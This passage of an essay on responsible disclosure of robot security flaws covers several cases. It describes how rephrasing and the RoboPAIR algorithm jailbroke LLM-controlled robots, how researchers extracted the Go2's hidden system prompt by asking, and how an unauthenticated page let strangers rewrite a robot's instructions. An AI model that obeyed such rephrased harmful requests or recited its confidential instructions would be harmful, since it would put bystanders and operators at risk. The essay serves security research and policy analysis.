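The results table supports publication better than this argument does. Across the three systems, rephrasing succeeded in 101 of 105 attempts and RoboPAIR in all 105. Three of the four additional successes came from one task, covert surveillance by the Jackal. An attacker without RoboPAIR could nearly always have succeeded by asking again more vaguely after a refusal, so withholding the algorithm would have protected very little. Robey and colleagues came close to saying this when they asked whether automated attacks like theirs were necessary.

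The same numbers also weaken the case for including the algorithm. If rephrasing was enough to jailbreak the robots, a short report about rephrasing would have been enough to warn makers and owners. RoboPAIR itself was mainly useful to other researchers, who needed a strong attack to test their defences against. That is a good reason to publish it, but it would have been just as good after a longer notice period.

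The argument from the table could also go out of date. If robots became better at recognising harmful requests that had simply been rephrased, an automated search for better wording would become more valuable to attackers. Yeke and colleagues' tests give some idea of whether this has happened. They used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model designed for robots, with six sets of images, most showing places where a robot or car might operate. The model accepted about 12% of harmful requests when they were worded plainly. With RoboPAIR and no added defence, it accepted between 17% and 81%, depending on the image set.

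However, another attack, from *BadRobot* (Zhang et al., 2025), beat RoboPAIR on all six sets. The first version of that study appeared in July 2024, three months before RoboPAIR, so an attacker who had never heard of RoboPAIR would still have had a better method available. These results call for some caution because Yeke and colleagues only asked the model to accept or reject each request and did not make a robot move. They also did not test the in-context rephrasing that had worked so well in 2024. Still, the results don't suggest that keeping RoboPAIR secret would have improved safety much, even two years later.

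### The Go2's hidden instructions

A system prompt is the standing instructions a firm gives a language model before the user says anything. Unitree kept the Go2's system prompt hidden, but the researchers got the robot to recite it by asking. They believed nobody had done this with a robot before. They printed an English translation in the paper's appendix, and Robey reproduced it in full in his post.

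The extracted text tells the model to play a cheerful pet called BenBen, lists 24 functions, most of them movements, and gives examples of conversations with the owner. It contains no passwords, but it was useful for the attack because RoboPAIR works best when it has a robot's system prompt and command list. The researchers gave the text to a copy of the language model on OpenAI's service and searched for jailbreaks there before trying the results on the robot.

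Once the text was public, anyone could do the same preparation without owning a Go2. An attacker would need a robot only for the attack itself, which slightly weakens the researchers' argument that the need for physical access would hold attackers back.

On the other hand, Unitree could not have relied on the text staying secret, because the robot would recite it to anyone who asked the right way. Publication also let readers check the researchers' description of it. Robey wrote that the instructions tell the Go2 to act "coquettishly" when it receives malicious requests. In the text he printed, that advice applies to requests beyond the robot's abilities or knowledge, and no rule covers harmful requests. A rule on formatting commands gives "absolute priority" to carrying them out correctly. Any refusals therefore probably came from OpenAI's training rather than Unitree's instructions, which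 a buyer would want to know.

The researchers could have made that point in a paragraph and sent the full text only to Unitree and OpenAI. Publishing the full text helped anyone who wanted to repeat the study, and probably did little harm because it was easy to extract. But they did not explain the decision in their discussion of responsible innovation, and it is not known whether Unitree agreed to it. If the draft they sent to Unitree included the appendix, the company at least had a chance to object.

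### Disclosure in later robot papers

Two papers from 2026 suggest that disclosure statements have not become more informative since RoboPAIR. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot from Pollen Robotics. Their 11 attempts to manipulate its language model through conversation all failed. But the robot's management page required no login, so anyone on the same network could replace the model's standing instructions. This is an ordinary software flaw rather than a jailbreak, but it can also make the robot follow a stranger's orders.

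RoboJailBench also differs because Yeke and colleagues tested existing attacks instead of inventing one. The table compares both papers with RoboPAIR.

| Question | Robey and colleagues | Akingbola and colleagues | Yeke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did they tell? | Three makers and unnamed AI companies | Pollen Robotics | Nobody mentioned |
| What did they send? | Findings and a draft paper | A private security advisory | Nothing mentioned |
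| How long before publication? | No dates given | Before submission, with no dates given | Not applicable |
| What did the vendors answer? | They discussed the work; details not given | Not reported | Not applicable |
| What did the vendors fix? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| What did the researchers release? | The method, example prompts and the Go2's system prompt; code promised | Working attack code, evidence and sample code for a repair | Code, data and attack prompts |

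Akingbola and colleagues reported the problem through a private advisory on GitHub, where Pollen Robotics publishes its software. This was a suitable channel because it reaches the people who maintain the code and creates a dated record. The researchers could have given that date in the paper but didn't. They recommended that Pollen Robotics require a login for changes to the robot's instructions and, by default, accept connections only from the computer running the software. They also published sample code for the login check, which left the company less work.

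But they published their attack code without saying whether Pollen Robotics had fixed the flaw. This is harder to defend than releasing RoboPAIR. A complete repair of the Go2 might never have come, but a missing login check has a known and fairly simple fix, and a short delay could have protected every owner who installed that fix. The researchers noted that someone had rewritten the history of the company's public code, so the exact version they attacked was no longer available there. The affected file was still in the current code, but they did not say whether it still contained the flaw.

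They also examined 59 public code repositories for the same weakness. Twelve held real applications combining a language model with a robot or similar agent, and they could read the source code of 11. Ten of those 11 let anyone change the system's state or operate it without logging in. They released the full list of repositories with their classifications, and the paper mentions no attempt to contact the maintainers of the ten. Most of these were hobby or student projects and the code was already public, so the added risk may be small. But one accepted commands for a robot's motors, and messaging each maintainer would not have taken long.

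Yeke and colleagues argued that their work was ethical because the attacks were already public, no robot had performed a harmful action and no person had been at risk. They added that developers could use the attack prompts to train safer models. Their ethics statement does not mention contacting Google, whose model they had attacked.

Researchers who reuse a public attack have a fair reason not to treat the method as a secret, but a weaker reason not to tell the vendor, because the attack's success against a particular new model is still new information about that model. Google may have run similar tests itself. But if the prompts are useful for training, as Yeke and colleagues argued, Google was best placed to use them, and sending them early would have taken almost no effort.

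Knowing whom to tell can be harder when the target is not a product. Zhang et al. tested BadRobot on research frameworks that connect a language model to a robot's controls, such as Code as Policies. Such a framework may have no company that supports it, and other laboratories may have copied and altered its code. A finder can still write to the framework's authors and the language model's developer, and give the dates of those messages in the paper.

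## Reporting flaws in a robot's own software, with and without the maker's cooperation

The robot makers in the RoboPAIR study could fairly say that part of the problem lay in someone else's language model. When the flaw is in a robot's own software, the maker can usually rewrite the code, so the finder only has to persuade the maker, who may not want to listen.

In 2017, *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, by Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security firm IOActive, reported nearly 50 such flaws in robots from several makers, including Universal Robots, whose mechanical arms work beside people in factories. In 2026, Universal Robots handled a critical flaw in the usual way. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, Vera Mens of the security company Claroty reported through CISA and CERT/CC that an attacker on a factory's local network could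 run commands on a robot. Universal Robots released a patch and urged every owner to install it.

Unitree has a more mixed record. Finders published four sets of flaws in its robots in less than a year, and their dealings with the company differed widely.

| Flaws | First contact with Unitree | Publication | What Unitree had fixed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (Go2, B2, G1 and H1 robots) | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | Nothing, according to the finders |
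| Two flaws in the Go2 | 29 October 2025 | 26 February 2026 | Both on the standard Go2, but one probably stays open on the EDU version |
| CVE-2026-1442 (update files) | None | 26 February 2026 | Nothing |
| UniBLEed (G1 EDU) | Spring 2026 | 27 August 2026 | The part on Unitree's servers |

### UniPwn

Two of the people behind UniPwn, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre (the researcher in the 2017 dispute with DJI), had already clashed with Unitree over the Go1, an older robot dog. They had found that it came with a remote-access service that let anyone see where the dogs were and watch through the cameras of those online. Makris told Axios, in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, that he could not say whether this was deliberate or sloppy programming.

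Unitree replied that "hackers illegally obtained the management key" for the service, which it then shut down. In a longer statement on TechBullion, it rejected the word "backdoor", which implies a deliberately hidden way in. It argued that any user who logged in could see the files, and that it had intended the service only to demonstrate remote control. It is unclear whether Unitree meant Makris and Finisterre by "hackers", but they could easily have taken it that way.

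UniPwn was a flaw that let one compromised Unitree robot infect others nearby. During wireless set-up, the company's newer robots all trusted the same built-in key and did not properly check what they received over Bluetooth. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) credits Konstantin Severov with the discovery and gives a timeline that begins on 14 May 2025 with an email and a post on one of Unitree's GitHub pages. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025), the finders also tried LinkedIn, and Unitree took two weeks to create an email address for security reports. On 20 July, Unitree told them a fix might take years. It stopped replying that month, and they published on 20 September, 129 days after first contact.

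Some delay was reasonable, because replacing a key that every robot shares probably means changing the robots and the phone app together. But failing to check incoming data is an old programming mistake with well-known remedies, and Unitree could have fixed that flaw sooner.

The finders' account has some weaknesses. PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots* quotes their complaint that Unitree gave them "No acknowledgment or remediation timeline", but "It may take years" is a rough timeline, although not a useful one. More importantly, IEEE Spectrum reported that Makris had posted the shared keys on X in July. Attackers therefore had an important part of the method about two months before the full publication, and the flaw was not secret for all of the 129 days.

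On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future". According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw Update Imminent*, it also defended its robots' design, saying that they work offline unless the owner connects them, and then transmit only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. Working offline is a sensible default, but it does not stop an attacker within Bluetooth range.

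Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, disputed the part about data. They found a G1 humanoid sending data about its battery, joints and software every five minutes without notifying its operator, though they could not confirm that it also sent sound or video. They still called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. That praise is hard to interpret because their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, while the paper describes the key that all the robots shared. On disclosure, they wrote only that they had reported the findings to the manufacturer before publication.

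Unitree's promised fixes did not arrive at once. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had left the flaw open.

### Two disclosures on the same day

Less than six weeks after UniPwn was published, another pair of researchers wrote to Unitree and had a much better experience. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and a colleague known as Ruikai bought a Go2 and found two ways to run their own code on it. They asked Unitree for the right reporting channel on 29 October 2025. Its security staff answered the next day and asked them to try the attack on a newer version of the robot's software. The first attack failed there, but the same day they found another that worked.

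The exchange nearly failed in November, when somebody passed the finders' private report outside Unitree and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory, apparently unaware that it was confidential, shared it on X. The finders had given Unitree a web address that nobody else had, so they could tell that the leak had started there. They got the post removed, took the page down and moved the conversation from email to the messaging service Telegram. The two finders kept working with Unitree, though many others would have published at that point and had a reasonable excuse. Unitree had reproduced both attacks by 18 November, and the next day it opened a Security Response Center, a public channel for reporting flaws.

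On 30 December the finders gave Unitree 60 days' notice of publication. Unitree released version V1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, and Laflamme's article appeared two days later. The finders took Unitree's word for an earlier fix and did not retest it. Laflamme praised the security staff as prompt and respectful, and thought Unitree needed more of them.

One flaw will probably remain on the EDU version of the Go2. Unitree attributed this to "the nature and requirements of that offering". Buyers of this version want to program the robot themselves, so Unitree may not be able to fix the flaw without removing something they paid for. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an attacker on the same network needs no login. A laboratory with an EDU robot should therefore put it on a separate network.

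On 30 December, the day Laflamme gave his notice, Makris contacted AHA! about a different weakness. Unitree protected its software updates with secret values that anyone could extract from the robot's software. Someone who had them could alter an update, and the robot would accept it as genuine. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that the flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was then selling. On 26 February, the day Laflamme's article appeared, AHA! published the flaw and Makris released a tool for opening and repacking the updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that nobody had tried to tell Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications".

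Makris had good reason to expect little from Unitree, which had stopped answering him seven months earlier and before that had talked about hackers when he and Finisterre exposed the Go1 service. The immediate danger was also limited, because AHA! knew of no public method for installing an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge. The tool also has a legitimate use, since it lets owners examine and change the software on their robots.

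But by the time Makris approached AHA!, the Security Response Center had been open for six weeks and Unitree had been answering Laflamme for two months. Makris may not have known about the correspondence, but the centre was public. AHA! could have forwarded the report and spared him any hostile reply. Unitree could have used the 58 days between his first message to AHA! and publication to work on the remedy AHA! suggested, a digital signature to prove where an update came from. AHA! also warned that the flaw would become much more valuable to anyone who found a way to hijack the update process. Past hostility is a weak reason to give a vendor no notice, because it is better handled by using a coordinator or setting a short deadline.

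### UniBLEed, and what Unitree has fixed since

In spring 2026, Laflamme reported two ways to take over the G1 EDU humanoid robot. One worked from the robot's local network and the other began over Bluetooth. Each gave an attacker control of the computer that runs the motors and cameras.

The Bluetooth attack also depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service. Each G1 had its own secret key, and the service would send it to anyone with an ordinary Unitree account without checking that they owned the robot. A hacked G1 could attack the next one in range, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

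Unitree added the missing ownership check in July and paid Laflamme $5,000 on 6 August. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that $4,000 of this was for the Bluetooth attack and that Laflamme described the collaboration as close to ideal. He published on 27 August. By then his original Bluetooth attack no longer worked, because an attacker now needed either an account linked to that robot or a key obtained earlier.

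The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported finding no guidance from Unitree that named a fixed version of the robot's own software. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws but had not said whether the public releases contained them.

According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, five days after he published, and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he has not checked this himself. If he could have learned the release date in advance, it would have been worth waiting for, because he could then have told owners exactly what to install.

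The separate keys also help to show whether Unitree ever fixed UniPwn. That attack relied on one key shared across the whole range, so giving each G1 its own key would have closed the easiest way in. On the Go2, Laflamme and Ruikai installed the older version V1.1.7 because UniPwn still worked on it, which suggests that it no longer worked on later versions. This evidence is indirect, and owners should not have to work out from other people's attack reports whether a flaw was fixed.

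Unitree has become much better at answering reports, but researchers are still finding serious flaws in its robots. On 24 October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a critical flaw in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks. Like UniPwn, it makes the robot run system commands that an attacker supplies. The affected versions come before V1.1.13, so owners who installed the February update may already be safe.

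### When the vendor does not answer

A finder who gets no reply from the vendor can try other contacts, a coordinator, the vendor's customers or the press, and can finally publish. All of these steps put more pressure on the vendor, and most also expose the flaw to more people.

Trying other contacts is the easiest step, and it is often enough if the first message went to the wrong place. In August 2025 a researcher who uses the name BobDaHacker found that the system for managing Pudu's service robots did not check whose robots a user was controlling. Pudu makes the cat-faced robot waiters seen in many restaurants, as well as robots that deliver medicine in hospitals. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker (2025) recounts writing to the sales, support and technical teams on 12 August, and to more than 50 employees nine days later, without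 getting a reply from anyone.

Writing to 50 people about a flaw is safe only if the message leaves out how to exploit it. The sender can say that they have found a serious flaw and need to reach whoever handles security, then share the details after getting a reply. The same applies to a public post on GitHub or LinkedIn. This delays the report by a few days and may cause some embarrassment.

A coordinator may have better contacts than the finder, and it can keep a public record after the finder has moved on. For example, CISA published its advisory on ECOVACS robot vacuums, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* (2025), on 15 May 2025. It updated the advisory on 10 July, when owners of every affected device could get a mitigation, so owners could follow progress on the same page.

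Working through a coordinator adds delay, and sometimes the flaw still isn't fixed. Modern Robotics reports that INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog used by armed forces. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and watch its cameras without logging in. INCIBE wrote in its advisory that "no solution has been reported at this time". The finder may also have to try more than one organisation. Laflamme first tried to reserve CVE numbers on 5 January 2026 and still had none on 20 February, when he asked the security company VulnCheck and got them within hours.

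Unlike a finder, customers have a business relationship with the vendor. When Pudu did not respond, BobDaHacker told Skylark and Zensho, two large Japanese restaurant groups, that anyone could control the robots in their restaurants. Pudu replied within 48 hours and fixed the flaws two days later. On 29 August BobDaHacker published an angry account claiming that Pudu had acted only because its revenue was at risk.

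Five days later, after a video call with the company, BobDaHacker added a correction. It said that the first emails had never reached the right people at Pudu, and that the company had started work as soon as it saw the report "through other channels" but had waited to reply until the fix was ready. The correction does not explain what happened to the 50 later emails or what the other channels were. Those channels may well have been the restaurant groups, since Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025) reports that both took the warning seriously. If so, writing to customers worked because it got the report to the right people, and Pudu may not have needed to be frightened into acting.

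The correction also shows one risk of this step. A finder who has gone to a vendor's customers is tempted to call the vendor negligent, and may be wrong. The vendor may also see the contact as an attempt to hurt its business, particularly if the finder has asked for a reward. Customers, like the hospital with the delivery robot, do not need the method, and the finder should avoid mentioning money to them. Customers don't always listen. Before Makris published UniPwn, he tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, and they ignored him.

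Journalists can reach people at a company whom a stranger cannot. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller, using an AI coding tool to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could have watched through their cameras. Azdoufal reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). DJI fixed it and promised him $30,000, the sum it had offered Finisterre in 2017.

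DJI gives a different account in DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*. The company says it discovered the problem itself in late January, and that two independent researchers later reported it through its bounty. If that is right, press attention probably mattered less than it seemed to. It would also be a clear case of rediscovery, which is a reason not to assume that keeping the flaw secret kept the cameras private.

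Publicity more clearly helped owners of Yarbo's robot mowers. Makris found that all of the company's robots shared the same built-in password, and that he could control thousands of them remotely. An attacker could even restart a mower after someone had pressed the emergency stop. He demonstrated this by having his own mower run him over, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). Testing on an empty lawn would have shown the same flaw with less risk.

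Yarbo admitted that the main findings were accurate, apologised and credited Makris. It reset the passwords, temporarily shut off its remote connections to the mowers, and promised a separate password for each robot and a dedicated security contact. But it kept the right to connect to customers' mowers, with better controls and records, and gave owners no way to refuse. A finder who goes to the press gives up much control over when the story appears and which details it includes. A reporter may also want to see the attack work, so the finder should agree beforehand on what to leave out.

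Publishing without a fix is the last step because it can't be undone. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) makes the usual case for it, that owners can at least learn of the problem and find a workaround. This only helps if there is a workaround they can use. For UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but he added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," which few owners could do.

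A researcher called tokay0 found that a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others, including those with cameras. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he told the maker, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026, and it acknowledged the report on 12 March. On 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July, but it missed that date. He published on 13 July, 134 days after his report.

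CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) reported that the researcher withheld the attack code. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) advised people to disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi if they did not need its remote features.

SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). Publication may have sped up the fix only slightly, since the company had already promised one for that month. But publication gave owners a chance to protect themselves in the final week before the fix, and gave SharkNinja a strong reason not to miss a second date.

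A finder does not have to take these steps in order. If a stranger could make a robot injure someone, the finder should warn its operators early, even while still looking for the right person at the vendor. If the worst a stranger could do is rename a restaurant robot, the finder has time to try every contact address at the vendor first.

### Why some reports led to fixes

The length of the notice period does not explain the difference. Unitree shipped nothing that closed UniPwn, though it had 129 days' notice, but it patched the standard model against the two Go2 flaws, of which it had 120 days' notice.

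Where the fix had to be made explains more. Pudu, DJI and SharkNinja could fix the main flaw on their own servers, and Unitree could fix the missing ownership check the same way, so owners didn't have to install anything. Flaws in a robot's own software take longer to fix because the update has to reach every robot. But server fixes can also be slow. SharkNinja only needed to narrow some permissions on its cloud service, yet it took more than four months.

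Whether the company had someone responsible for handling reports also mattered. Unitree created a security address while UniPwn was already under discussion, and Pudu set one up only after its own case. Once Unitree had a working security team, Laflamme got answers within a day. Even a good team may leave a flaw unfixed if the fix would remove something the company wants to keep, such as open access on the EDU robots or Yarbo's remote connection.

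It's harder to say why Unitree changed. Both cooperative disclosures came from Laflamme and both hostile ones involved Makris, so the finders' manner and history with the company may have played a part. Laflamme thought Unitree was trying to regain researchers' trust after UniPwn. The dates fit this, since the company answered him promptly about a month after the bad publicity. If he was right, publishing UniPwn helped later finders more than it initially helped the robots' owners.

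These cases are a poor guide to how often robot makers fix their flaws. A finder who gets a quick reply and repair may never write about it, whereas one who hears nothing for months has a better story to publish. Other finders give up or are scared off by a lawyer's letter, and don't publish the flaws they found. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A rival's much more expensive robot may look safer only because fewer people have been able to test it.

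A new database gives a broader view, though it has some of the same problems. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a collection of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics reports that 127 of the collection's 255 robot records, or 49.8%, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The true share of robot flaws that have been fixed could be higher, because some makers repair flaws without announcing it, or lower, because the collection omits unpublished flaws.

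Most of the dates in these cases also come from the finders. The account of the Pudu case changed a good deal after one video call, and some of the other accounts might change too if the vendors published their own records.

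## Deciding how long to wait before publishing

A finder usually names a publication date in the first report. If the date is too early, attackers learn about the flaw before the vendor has fixed it, but if it is too late, an attacker may find the flaw independently while owners still don't know about it. For most of the past decade a finder could choose 90 days without much thought, but in November 2026 Google and Anthropic announced that they would cut their own limits for serious flaws to 30 days.

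### Notice periods in 2026

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised the 90-day limit. Under its 2021 *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. A flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published at once, though it could allow 14 more days when a fix was nearly ready.

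In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero was dropping this policy because AI had made its timeline "clearly insufficient". The team now publishes each flaw at a set deadline after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline is 90 days for now, and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). Project Zero has also dropped the 14-day extension and the 30 days for installation. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already using, and hardware makers may occasionally get longer. Project Zero gave chip makers 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in their processors.

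Anthropic announced its change three days later. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the disclosure deadline falls from 90 days to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The software in some robots could reasonably qualify.

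OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no timetable for publishing flaws the company finds in others' software. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor can't be reached or has not acted diligently. OpenAI explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models would find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Google and Anthropic also expect AI to find more flaws, but have drawn the opposite conclusion.

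Two robot-related policies are more conventional. CERT/CC has long published 45 days after the first report, though it may shorten or extend that period in unusual cases. Alias Robotics, the security company where Mayoral-Vilches works, has used a 90-day period.

| Who publishes | Time from report to publication | Extra time for a slow fix | Wait after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | Rarely, for hardware | None |
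| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | Usually 30 days for full details |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | Open-ended | No fixed time |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | In unusual cases | No fixed time |

A written deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the finder keeps to it. In June 2026 VulnCheck complained that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. The extension helped overworked maintainers, but it also gave them less reason to believe the next deadline.

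### A simple model of the harm

Suppose a secret flaw does *r* units of expected harm a day, because an attacker may find it independently, and a public but unfixed flaw does *a* units a day. The finder publishes on day *T* and the fix arrives on day *P*. If publication comes first, the total harm is *rT* + *a*(*P* − *T*). If the fix comes first, the total harm is *rP*.

This example assumes, for easy arithmetic, that *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 1, so a public flaw is ten times as dangerous as a secret one. If the researcher publishes on day 90 and the vendor fixes the flaw on day 120, the total risk is 39, with 9 from the secret period and 30 from the public one. If the researcher stays silent and the vendor, under no pressure, takes 400 days to fix the flaw, the total risk is 40.

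The totals are almost equal, even though publication brings the fix forward by 280 days. If the vendor would have finished the fix on day 120 anyway, the total harm without publication would have been only 12, and publishing on day 90 would have more than tripled it. The finder will rarely know what the vendor would do without a deadline, and so has to estimate it.

A deadline does the most good when the vendor fixes the flaw before it passes. A vendor that hurries and finishes on day 85 reduces the harm to 8.5. If 19 of 20 vendors fix their flaws by day 90 and one takes until day 120, the average harm is at most 10.5, compared with 18 if they had no deadline and each took 180 days. Publishing the twentieth flaw before it is fixed makes that case worse, but it keeps the threat of publication credible for the other 19. That can justify a strict rule for a finder who reports hundreds of flaws.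 Someone who will only ever report on one robot has much less to gain from a reputation for strictness.

Severity doesn't change the best date in this model, because a flaw that is twice as harmful doubles both *r* and *a*. According to Help Net Security, Project Zero similarly argues for ignoring severity because, in its view, a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it. The best argument for Anthropic's shorter limit on serious flaws is that maintainers can't fix everything at once, and the limit shows them which flaws to fix first.

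### Slow installation, precautions and fixes that never come

The model treats a flaw as fixed on the day the update comes out, but a robot stays vulnerable until its owner installs it. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. Suppose the update comes out on day 60 and owners take another 40 days to install it. If attackers learn nothing from the update and the finder keeps the details private until day 100, the harm is 10. If attackers can find the flaw on the day of the update by comparing the new software with the old, the harm is 6 before the update and 40 after it, for a total of 46, whatever the finder does.

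Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait after a fix is released before publishing the details. Project Zero's Silvanovich argues that language models have made it so quick to turn a patch into an attack that waiting another 30 days only gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, to give users time to install the fix. Project Zero's argument is strongest for open-source software, where anyone can read the change. A robot maker may encrypt its updates, which makes the change harder to study, but Makris's tool for unpacking Unitree's updates suggests that encryption can't always be relied on. When the maker fixes a flaw on its own servers, there is no update for owners to install or attackers to study, so the finder can publish as soon as someone has checked the fix.

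A robot maker that builds someone else's software into its robot adds another delay. Attackers can read the software's fix while the robot maker is still preparing its own update. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial meant to shorten this gap (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of each report, the team would publish the vendor, the product and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw. A robot maker that uses the software would then know to expect a fix. An attacker would learn which software has a flaw, but that is little help in a large program.

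Publication can also reduce harm if owners take precautions, such as disconnecting the robot or putting it on a separate network. If precautions prevent half the harm during the public period, the total in the first example falls from 39 to 24. A private warning to known operators is better because they can take the same precautions without attackers learning of the flaw.

When no fix is coming, as with many jailbreaks and some abandoned robots, the decision depends on how much harm precautions can prevent. Staying silent causes *r* harm a day for as long as the robots stay in use, and publishing causes *a* harm a day, minus whatever precautions prevent. With the values above, publication is better only if precautions prevent more than 90% of the harm, which is hard to achieve when the owner of a robot mower doesn't read security news. The threshold is lower when attackers are likely to find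 the flaw by themselves. If *r* were 0.5, for example, precautions would only have to prevent more than half the harm.

### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) is the best-known measurement of how publication affects vendors. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and estimated that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day.

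This effect is large, but smaller than the example above assumes. If a vendor would need another 400 days on average without publication, and publication makes a patch two and a half times as likely each day, the average wait falls to 160 days. At *a* = 1, the harm over those days is 160, compared with 40 for staying silent. For the speedup alone to justify publishing, the vendor would have to become more than ten times as fast.

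However, the estimate leaves out the work vendors do because they know a deadline is approaching, which is much of the deadline's benefit. It also reflects an older software industry, in which fewer products updated automatically.

Project Zero's record is better evidence of how the threat of publication affects vendors. In an FAQ it updated until July 2025, Project Zero (2019) recalled that its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, counting those that used the 14-day extension. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. Project Zero was assessing its own policy without a comparison group, and vendors also got better at security over those years for other reasons. Still, those reasons are unlikely to fully explain a change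 from many fixes taking more than six months to nearly all taking about three.

The same figures show how much the old extension mattered. After it became available in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra fortnight. Only 60, or 3%, became public without a patch. If Project Zero had allowed no extension and vendors had worked at the same pace, 298 flaws, or about 15%, would have become public unpatched. Some vendors would surely have worked faster, though, because a firm that can get 104 days has less reason to finish in 90.

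Robot makers probably would not respond as well. Project Zero mostly deals with organisations that already have people to handle security reports, whereas Unitree had not fixed UniPwn after 129 days. Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because it typically publishes one link in a chain and an attacker must find the rest. Many robot flaws can be exploited on their own, as the password shared by Yarbo's mowers could. For a flaw like that, *a* is much larger than Project Zero's experience suggests.

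A shorter second deadline is easier to justify when the vendor's fix doesn't work. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, normally allowed 120 days. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that it cut this to 30 days for critical flaws that a patch had failed to fix and that attackers were likely to use. By then the vendor already understands the problem, and attackers may have learned about it from the failed patch.

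### How often someone else finds the same flaw

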